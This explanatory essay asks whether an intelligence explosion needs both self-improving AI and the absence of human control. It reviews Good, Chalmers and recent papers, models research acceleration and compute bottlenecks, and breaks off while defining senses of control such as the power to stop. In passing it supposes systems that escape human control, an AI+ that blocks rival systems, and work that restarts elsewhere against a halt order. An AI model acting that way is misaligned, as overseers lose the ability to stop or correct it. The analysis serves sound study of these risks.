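# Does an intelligence explosion require both self-improving AI and the absence of human control?

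## The two-condition argument and what counts as an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that advances which would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Until recently, academics largely ignored it, and it was discussed mainly by futurists, on internet forums and in science fiction. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and conclude from preliminary evidence that an explosion is possible. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

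A common line of thought about this prospect holds that two things must come together before an explosion can happen: AI that improves AI, and people who fail to stop it. As an argument it runs:

1. An intelligence explosion occurs only if AI systems can drive their own improvement.
2. An intelligence explosion occurs only if people do not stop that process, or cannot.
3. Therefore an intelligence explosion requires both self-improving AI and the absence of human control.

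The wording of the argument here is a reconstruction. Both ideas are old, and many writers discuss them together, but no single text seems to be the source of the argument in this form, so judging it requires going back to the writers who contributed each idea.

The argument has practical appeal because, if each condition is necessary, removing either one prevents an explosion. A society that keeps the ability to shut AI down would then not need to settle the hard technical question of how fast AI could improve itself. A condition is necessary if the result cannot occur without it, and sufficient if the result always follows when it holds. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient to start one. The argument is only that both conditions are necessary. Both could hold without an explosion, for instance if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

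Step 3 does not clearly follow from step 2. People who could halt the process but choose to let it run satisfy step 2, because they do not stop it, yet it would be odd to say they have no control. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which of its several senses "control" has here.

### Good's loop and his proviso

Writers have discussed speed and control together since the start of the subject. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. In the passage, Turing treats the takeover as a consequence of the machines' growing ability, not a precondition for it.

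Most later authors quote Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argues that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to ...".

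Writers who quote Good often leave out his proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) ends its quotation just before the proviso, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) ends its quotation a sentence earlier. Good himself remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone outside science fiction raised the point.

Restoring the proviso about docility brings control into the passage, but it does not make the absence of control a condition for an explosion. The proviso qualifies Good's claim about the last invention. His claim about the explosion comes in the sentence before, and it rests on the machine's ability to design better machines, whether or not it is docile. Good even hoped for a docile machine, since his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He describes an explosion that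 people might come through with control intact. He is therefore a good source for the self-improvement loop and the worry about control, but a poor one for the claim that an explosion requires the absence of control.

His "unquestionably" is also open to doubt. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy noted on its blog that if machine design has steeply diminishing returns, a self-improving system might improve at little more than a constant pace.

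### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers put Good's reasoning into a form that critics can check line by line. He uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The argument, slightly reworded, is then:

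1. Absent defeaters, AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Absent defeaters, then, AI++ will arrive before too long.

The time limits are deliberately generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

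The third premise contains Good's loop. The first system above human level is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, δ. If each system can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, and does so, then by mathematical induction the sequence eventually reaches superintelligence. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a hundred steps of δ are enough to reach superintelligence, the thesis only has to hold for a hundred generations. But it could fail before then. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, those gains never total more than about 21 per cent.

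That sort of failure is not a defeater in his sense. A defeater is something that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity to create intelligent systems which they do have. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances. They include disasters, such as a global war or a nanotechnological accident, and shortages of resources such as energy or money.
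- Motivational defeaters are disinclination, where those who could build the next system do not care to, and active prevention, which might use legal, financial or military means.

The motive can come from machines as well as people. An AI+ might decline to build a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it concludes that a successor is not in its interests. It might also prevent other systems from being more ambitious.

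Only some items on this list count as human control, whose absence is the second condition of the two-condition argument. Active prevention by people clearly counts, and so does human disinclination, since a society that no longer wants the next system and does not build it has stopped the process. War and energy shortages end the process without anyone controlling it, and an AI+ that blocks its rivals does so without human involvement. A system that declines to build a successor because people designed it to decline is harder to classify. Nobody intervenes when the process halts, but the designers caused the halt, so it probably counts as human control.

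The two-condition argument omits parts of Chalmers's analysis, which he sums up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". Self-amplification is the first condition. The absence of human prevention falls under manifestation, but an explosion also requires the absence of wars and shortages, and the machines must be willing. The two-condition argument leaves out correlation entirely. Correlation means that improving the self-amplifying capacity, such as programming ability, also improves other capacities, such as the ability to do science or wage war. Without it, systems could become explosively better at programming and stay mediocre at the rest.

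In another respect, the two-condition argument claims more than Chalmers does. His argument requires only that no defeater actually occurs, so it is unaffected if people could prevent an explosion but do not. His defeaters are therefore a clear precedent for the condition that people do not stop an explosion, but not for the stronger condition that they cannot.

Chalmers did not claim to settle how likely the defeaters are. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but found it far from obvious that any would occur, or that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create it first. In a reply to Chalmers, the philosopher Prinz (2013) stressed that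 the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters.

Chalmers also narrowed his definition of "defeater" to keep his conclusion from being nearly trivial. If the word meant anything that would prevent an explosion, his conclusion would amount to saying that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. The two-condition argument can become nearly trivial in a similar way, depending on how "explosion" is defined.

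### Self-improvement and takeoff

Two neighbouring terms need fixing first, because people often use them as if they were synonyms for an intelligence explosion.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, explains "recursive" with the example of tracing someone's ancestors. One names the parents, then asks who their parents were, and so on, using each answer to ask the next question. Similarly, people ask an AI system for a better one, then ask that one for its successor.

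Usage varies widely. Ord applies the term "very inclusively", counting systems that rewrite their own files, systems that build new systems, cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic's definition, which the Harvard Gazette quotes, covers only a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam finds people using the term even for AI that only makes human researchers more productive.

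The choice of definition determines whether recursive self-improvement has already begun. According to Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Ord counts AI that helps write the code for new AI systems as an example of the feedback loop at work. Anthropic's own definition excludes such coding because people still direct the research. Under the inclusive definition, the world has had recursive self-improvement for some time without an intelligence explosion. The first condition must therefore require that AI research done by AI can sustain its own acceleration.

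Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level, however fast it happens. If AI systems matched the best human minds one January and far surpassed them by the next, the takeoff would have lasted a year. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) makes the usual distinction between a hard takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, and a soft one, which lasts perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them.

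In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, the economist Robin Hanson describes the standard example of a hard takeoff, or "foom", though he does not expect one himself. A small team discovers a big innovation in the architecture of its single AI system. Performance leaps, and the system soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. The usual example of a soft takeoff is the forecast of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in which AI becomes steadily more useful for AI research and progress speeds up without a sudden jump.

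According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductory articles, Christiano nevertheless thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely". This is consistent, because a takeoff can be continuous and still end up very fast. If AI made five years' worth of progress in eight months, going from human level to superintelligence, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition and a soft takeoff by Sarma's timescale. A hard takeoff also does not require recursive self-improvement. AISafety.info reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson at length on the subject, now thinks human engineers may produce big enough leaps through ordinary improvements to AI before self-improvement begins. If superintelligence arrived suddenly that way, it would be a hard takeoff but, by most definitions, not an intelligence explosion.

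Sarma connects takeoff speed to control only loosely. He says a soft takeoff may give people opportunities to step in if early systems have design flaws. He also argues that if the systems have the right goals, a hard takeoff would be *less* disruptive than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more insight. The assumption about goals is a very large one, but the position is coherent. It would contradict itself if a hard takeoff were by definition one that goes against human wishes.

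### Six definitions compared

Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on how fast it must happen, how intelligent the systems must become and whether people must lose control. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines it as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of systems creates more intelligent systems. Muehlhauser (2012) requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans" and does not specify a speed.

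Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives two definitions of an intelligence explosion in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from AI. One definition is her own, and the other comes from a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers how likely an explosion was.

| Definition | Rate of progress | Level reached | Loss of control included? |
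|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, in his reply | "Rapid", with no figure | Superintelligence | No |
| Muehlhauser | No rate given | A program that vastly outperforms humans | No |
| AI Impacts survey, as Hastings-Woodhouse reports it | Technological progress more than ten times faster, over less than five years | No level given | No |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, for the Future of Life Institute | Very rapid growth, starting at a discrete point | Superintelligence, as the product | Partly: "perhaps uncontrollable", with a point of no return |
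| Chan and colleagues | Years of advances in months or less | No level given | No; they list it among the risks |
| Ord | Rapidly escalating capabilities | No level given | No |

"Intelligence explosion" can refer to how fast AI improves or to how capable it becomes, and a case can meet one definition without meeting the other. Superintelligence that took twenty years to arrive would satisfy the conclusion of Chalmers's original argument, which sets generous time limits, but Chan and colleagues would not count it as an explosion. They would count five years of progress made in six months, even if it then stalled a little above human experts and so fell short of Chalmers's superintelligence. Ord adds that many recent models of the process measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. Strictly, these models describe a "labour explosion", in which the same hardware does the work of ever more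 researchers, who need not be any cleverer.

There is more agreement about control, which five of the six definitions leave out. Chan and colleagues treat loss of control as something an explosion could make more likely. They also want governments to find ways to "steer and constrain" an explosion, which would be a strange aim if explosions were uncontrollable by definition. Ord likewise lists "retaining meaningful human control" among the restrictions people might place on recursive self-improvement.

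Hastings-Woodhouse is the exception, but she hedges. She describes the growth as "perhaps uncontrollable", and says that if humanity loses control of AI systems at the point of no return, it will not be able to regain it. She does not say that the loss must occur, and later in the same article she describes the benefits an explosion could bring if people succeed in controlling the systems it produces.

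The older word "singularity" brings uncontrollability more fully into the definition. IBM's *What is the technological singularity?* describes the theory that progress could become so rapid that humans would be "unable to foresee, mitigate or halt the process". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* urges people to act before the emerging singularity passes beyond human influence. Chalmers, like many others, uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably, so a reader can easily apply the stronger meaning of "singularity" to "intelligence explosion" without noticing.

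### The substitution check

Before weighing evidence for the two-condition argument, a reader should find out how its proponent defines "intelligence explosion" and replace the term with that definition.

Under Chan and colleagues' definition, step 2 becomes the claim that years of AI advances happen within months or less only if people do not, or cannot, stop the process. This is a claim about the world, and the part about people being unable to stop the process may well be false, because a company with full power to halt its research could decide every week to continue.

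Under IBM's description, step 2 becomes the claim that a process people cannot halt occurs only if people cannot halt it. This is true by definition, so no experiment or incident could count for or against it. It would be true even if AI never improved again, or improved a thousandfold under perfect supervision. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's description, step 2 is a factual claim, because the growth is only "perhaps" uncontrollable. That leaves open whether an intelligence explosion requires the absence of human control.

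An intelligence explosion can be defined as uncontrollable, but people may then take false comfort from hearing that one can't happen while humans keep control. Suppose a laboratory gets through five years of AI progress in six months while its board can still switch everything off and decide what the systems work on. This is an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by one that requires uncontrollability, even if both sides agree on all the facts. Several of the dangers would be present under either definition. Chan and colleagues worry that capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, and that a state or company in firm command of such systems could escape the checks on its power.

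The mistake is hardest to see when the definition changes partway through the argument. Someone supports step 2 with a definition of "intelligence explosion" that includes the absence of human control, then concludes that AI progress cannot reach explosive *speed* while people can shut the AI off. This doesn't follow, because the definition doesn't limit how fast AI can progress under human control.

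Step 1, the claim that an intelligence explosion needs AI-driven improvement, is close to true by definition, because nearly every definition in the table mentions AI's part in improving AI. That is probably why hardly anyone contests it. People disagree about whether the first condition can be met, since AI research done by AI would have to sustain its own acceleration.

Anthropic's narrow definition of recursive self-improvement can make the two conditions look like one. If self-improvement has to be *fully autonomous*, people are already absent from the research before the question of human control comes up. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports a similar fear, that humanity hands its fate to the machines when recursive self-improvement begins. The fear may be justified, but it needs an argument, because people who no longer do the research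 may still be able to cut off the computers that do it.

Forecasters who treat the arrival of superintelligence and the loss of control as separate events can give them different odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027, and calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. Those judgements would make little sense if the two events were the same.

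Chan and colleagues' definition is therefore the most useful of the six for judging the argument. It allows for explosions that people control as well as ones they do not, so evidence can bear on the second condition. One weakness is that it sets no minimum duration, so a burst that packed three years of progress into six months and then faded would count, just as a lasting acceleration would.

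## Testing whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Chan and colleagues describe a loop that could meet the first of the argument's two conditions. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they amount to a larger research workforce, which builds better AI systems and so grows again. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and working methods behind AI. A company can put an improved system to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

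The AI research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models produce one at a time). On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for a factor of ten either way. They assume that systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's, but that may be wrong at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that early systems will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

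Research gets harder as it advances, so even a huge workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration. Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Later doublings come faster still if the work keeps growing at that rate. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

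### The research equation

Economists have an equation for the same contest between a growing workforce and harder problems. Ord takes it from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software. The simplest measure is efficiency, or how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A improves.
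- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ describes how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, or "fishing out".

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, the percentage growth of A slows down over time. Full automation changes this because L no longer stays fixed. If C is the computing power available for AI researchers, then L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

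dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises.

The letter r means different things in the two papers. Ord uses it for 1+λ−β, the exponent on A in the automated equation. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and Chan and colleagues' r is 2. Both are above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so acceleration begins at the same threshold in both papers, but using one paper's value of r in the other's formula will give the wrong speed.

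The step L = CA is easiest to defend when an improvement makes AI cheaper to run. Improvements in training usually produce a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could be wrong in either direction. For example, one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, which would make capability gains more valuable than the equation implies.

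### Diminishing returns and the tenfold projection

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could stop the loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. The returns to research effort measure the first. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives central estimates of these returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. A value of 1.4, for example, means that each doubling of research effort brings 1.4 doublings of software quality.

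The central estimates are all above 1, the threshold for sustained acceleration, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide. They run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1. Forethought reports similar estimates by the research group Epoch AI for other kinds of software, including 1.4 for computer vision and 1.1 for linear programming. The estimate for computer chess is 0.8, which is too low to sustain acceleration.

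Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to project how quickly progress could speed up after full automation:

1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
2. A tenfold growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. The authors round this up to nine.
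3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training.
4. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 17 months.

Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that neither computing power nor data runs short, and that λ and β stay the same while software becomes about 500 times better. It is cautious in starting from today's pace of progress, since the arrival of millions of automated researchers might immediately speed it up. Forethought guesses that the doubling time could then fall to a month or two.

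In another respect it is generous, because an average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord's version of the equation doesn't allow λ to exceed 1, on the assumption that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. Capping λ at 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Progress still accelerates, but its speed depends on an estimate of λ that many economists would find surprising.

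The projection also covers software alone. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and that more computing power accounts for the rest. If that is right and hardware stopped improving, making software progress ten times faster would make overall progress only about five times faster than it is today. A year of AI progress at today's pace would take about ten weeks.

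The estimates come from a period when computing power grew very quickly. Some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true returns on fixed hardware are lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the returns. Researchers also have to guess how much labour produced the progress. Ho and Whitfill count the authors who publish in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed. They say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments to replace some of the guesswork.

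Early evidence about AI researchers is less encouraging than the historical evidence about human ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If a thousand copies of an agent all find the same easy improvements, they contribute less than a thousand researchers would, and L = CA overstates the workforce. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one task, and better agents may level off later.

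### Computing power and data

AI research needs computing power both to run AI researchers and to test ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether progress would still accelerate if AI supplied unlimited thought but the number of experiments stayed fixed. In their analysis, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thought can make up for fewer experiments, for instance through better experimental design. If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually limits progress, however much thought AI supplies.

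If σ is above 1, acceleration requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If σ is below 1, acceleration requires that ideas get easier to find as software improves, so that β is negative. In that case, even a fixed group of human researchers would produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this "fairly implausible".

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, so they could infer how readily one replaces the other from how companies changed their mix of the two. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that research labor and computing power are good substitutes. But the largest models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as they are. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for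 this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that the two inputs can't replace each other at all.

It is hard to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. The estimates of σ would not change if the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio was constant, but a drifting ratio could badly distort the second estimate. The underlying question is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate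 from very small experiments to some extent, but nobody knows how far they can extrapolate.

A bottleneck can also leave room for a large speedup. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which thought and computing power are poor substitutes. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit rules out endless acceleration, but it would still allow about two and a half years of progress at the normal pace in a single month.

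Scarce computing power could also hold back progress by limiting the benefits of new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If companies stopped adding computing power, AI researchers might keep inventing better algorithms but lack computers big enough to benefit from them. However, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they knew large computers were coming. If hardware stopped growing, they might instead look for algorithms that make better use of smaller runs.

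Data may matter more in some fields than in others. An AI system working on AI research can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster, while in biology it may have to wait for laboratory experiments. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, although models can partly replace it by learning from their own attempts at mathematics and coding. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider an acceleration in a narrow set of easily checked skills more likely in the near term than a broad one. Chalmers's "correlation" was meant to cover this gap between narrow and broad improvement.

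### Tasks and processes that resist acceleration

Suppose AI can do nine tenths of researchers' work but people must do the other tenth. The researchers can then spend all their time on that tenth and finish it ten times as fast. Progress speeds up at most tenfold, however fast the AI gets, until AI can also do some of the remaining tasks.

Whether these tasks prevent an explosion depends on how quickly their number shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which each 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises the research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. Because the tasks complement each other, greater efficiency alone can't make up for the limits on human work, so AI also has to take over more of the human tasks. Chan and colleagues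 cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. This shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will matter.

Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that ends early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. If that code already reaches 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, even perfect AI programmers could only double its speed. Progress in AI could therefore come in spurts, as systems exhaust one kind of improvement before learning to make another.

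Long processes are a separate problem because extra researchers can't always shorten them. The main example is a training run, which can take three months or more. In the tenfold projection, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, so the ninth takes only about two weeks, which is too short for such a run. The projection works only if most improvements don't need a new run, or if runs become much shorter. Companies can improve an existing model after its main training, and more efficient training reaches the same level of ability sooner, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time, and regards it as a neglected limit on any explosion.

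### How strong the loop is now

The condition that λ exceed β applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people do much of the work. In their model it is if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The returns to research effort, λ/β again, except that effort now includes computing power as well as labour. The authors set this at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year.
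- The increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI, which is the least certain number.
- The increase in AI capability that comes from better algorithms. They put this at 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

The middle number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so at the threshold each doubling of efficiency roughly doubles research effort, as in Forethought's toy model.

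To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that comes to about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the staff's own estimate and because faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

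It is reasonable to conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but plausible changes in the estimates would reverse that conclusion. If the returns to research effort were about 1.8, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, 9 per cent per point would already be enough. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more than it used to, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

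### The sceptics' case

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert argues that AI is becoming more reliable at a wide range of tasks rather than superhuman at a few. He expects AI to be far better than people at finishing a coding task or finding a bug, but thinks the systems programmers work on will still have largely the same constraints. If he is right, excellent, inexpensive AI coding would not remove most of the obstacles to faster AI research.

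In the test results that Cunningham and colleagues collect, recent models usually beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. These results seem to show both the narrow superiority that Lambert doubts and the persistent constraints he expects.

Another objection is that people still make every choice that matters, including what to research, which experiments get scarce computing power and when to train the next model. On this view, AI is only a powerful tool, and "self-improvement" is a misleading name for people improving AI with its help. This may well describe most AI research today. But the research equation describes how much research gets done, regardless of who is in charge. A laboratory whose director sets the goals can still accelerate if AI does more and more of the work needed to reach them. Cunningham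 and colleagues allow for this by separating the *ability* of AI to do research as well and as cheaply as people from the decision to let it do so.

The objection is stronger when the choices take a lot of skilled human time. A director who approves a research plan once a month slows research very little, but researchers who must judge the result of every experiment could limit the whole process. Good judgement about research, which researchers often call "taste", would then be one of the tasks that are hard to automate. But AI may come to do this too. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

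### Whether an explosion needs self-improvement

So far the loop has run through software, but AI could also speed up its own progress by improving chip technology or increasing chip production.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | What slows each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Experiments and training runs, which can take months |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and the methods for making them | Research on new manufacturing methods, which can take decades |
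| Chip production | The number of chips made | Building factories and power supplies, and paying for them |

Ord describes an early model of the chip technology loop by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI takes over the work of making chips faster, and faster chips speed up the AI researchers, even if their software doesn't improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Real chips won't follow this pattern for long, because each improvement has needed more labour and money than the last, and factories take time to build.

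In a chip production explosion, AI might run the robots that build and operate chip factories. Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which a company earns more from better AI, spends the revenue on more chips and trains better AI on them. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if AI never improved an algorithm. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. AI companies also currently fund much of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue.

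The first condition in the two-condition argument is that AI must drive its own improvement. A chip technology explosion fits this condition if "self-improvement" includes AI building better hardware for its successors. The revenue loop fits much less well, because the AI systems could spend all their time working for customers while people design the chips and the next model. The first condition is too narrow if it refers only to AI doing research on AI.

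People could also make a dramatic advance without any of these loops, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of a hard takeoff through ordinary engineering. The research equation gives little reason to expect such progress to keep accelerating, since a fixed number of people make slower percentage progress as ideas get harder to find. But the equation describes smooth average progress, so it can't rule out a single large discovery. Such a discovery could be just as dangerous as an intelligence explosion, and a society that watched only for self-improving AI would miss it.

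The first condition may also be too strict. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, but their definition sets no minimum duration, so a large one-time speed-up could also meet it. In the formula that caps progress at about 30 times its normal pace, acceleration eventually stops, but years of advances could arrive within months. Forethought calculates that even in a fizzle, software could improve about 30-fold in the first year if the returns to research effort were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month. At a more ordinary rate of one doubling every six months, the same improvement would take nearly two and a half years.

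## Deciding what "control" means

The second condition of the argument is that human control is absent. Whether a particular AI project meets this condition depends on which human ability "control" refers to. It could mean understanding the project or being able to shut it down, and a person may have either ability without the other. For example, a director may be able to shut down a research programme without understanding it.

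Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who write at length about losing control often don't first establish what control is. In arguments about takeoff, "control" usually means one of four things: the power to stop, steering, oversight, or approval at each step.

### Four senses of control

Power to stop is the ability of a named person or body to halt the process and keep it halted, whether or not they use it. People mean this when they say someone can always pull the plug. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, includes halting a system in its definition of control. Chan and colleagues want data centre operators and AI companies to develop ways of pausing particular research workloads, which is the same ability on a smaller scale. Power to stop is absent if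 the person responsible orders a halt and the work continues, or restarts elsewhere against the order.

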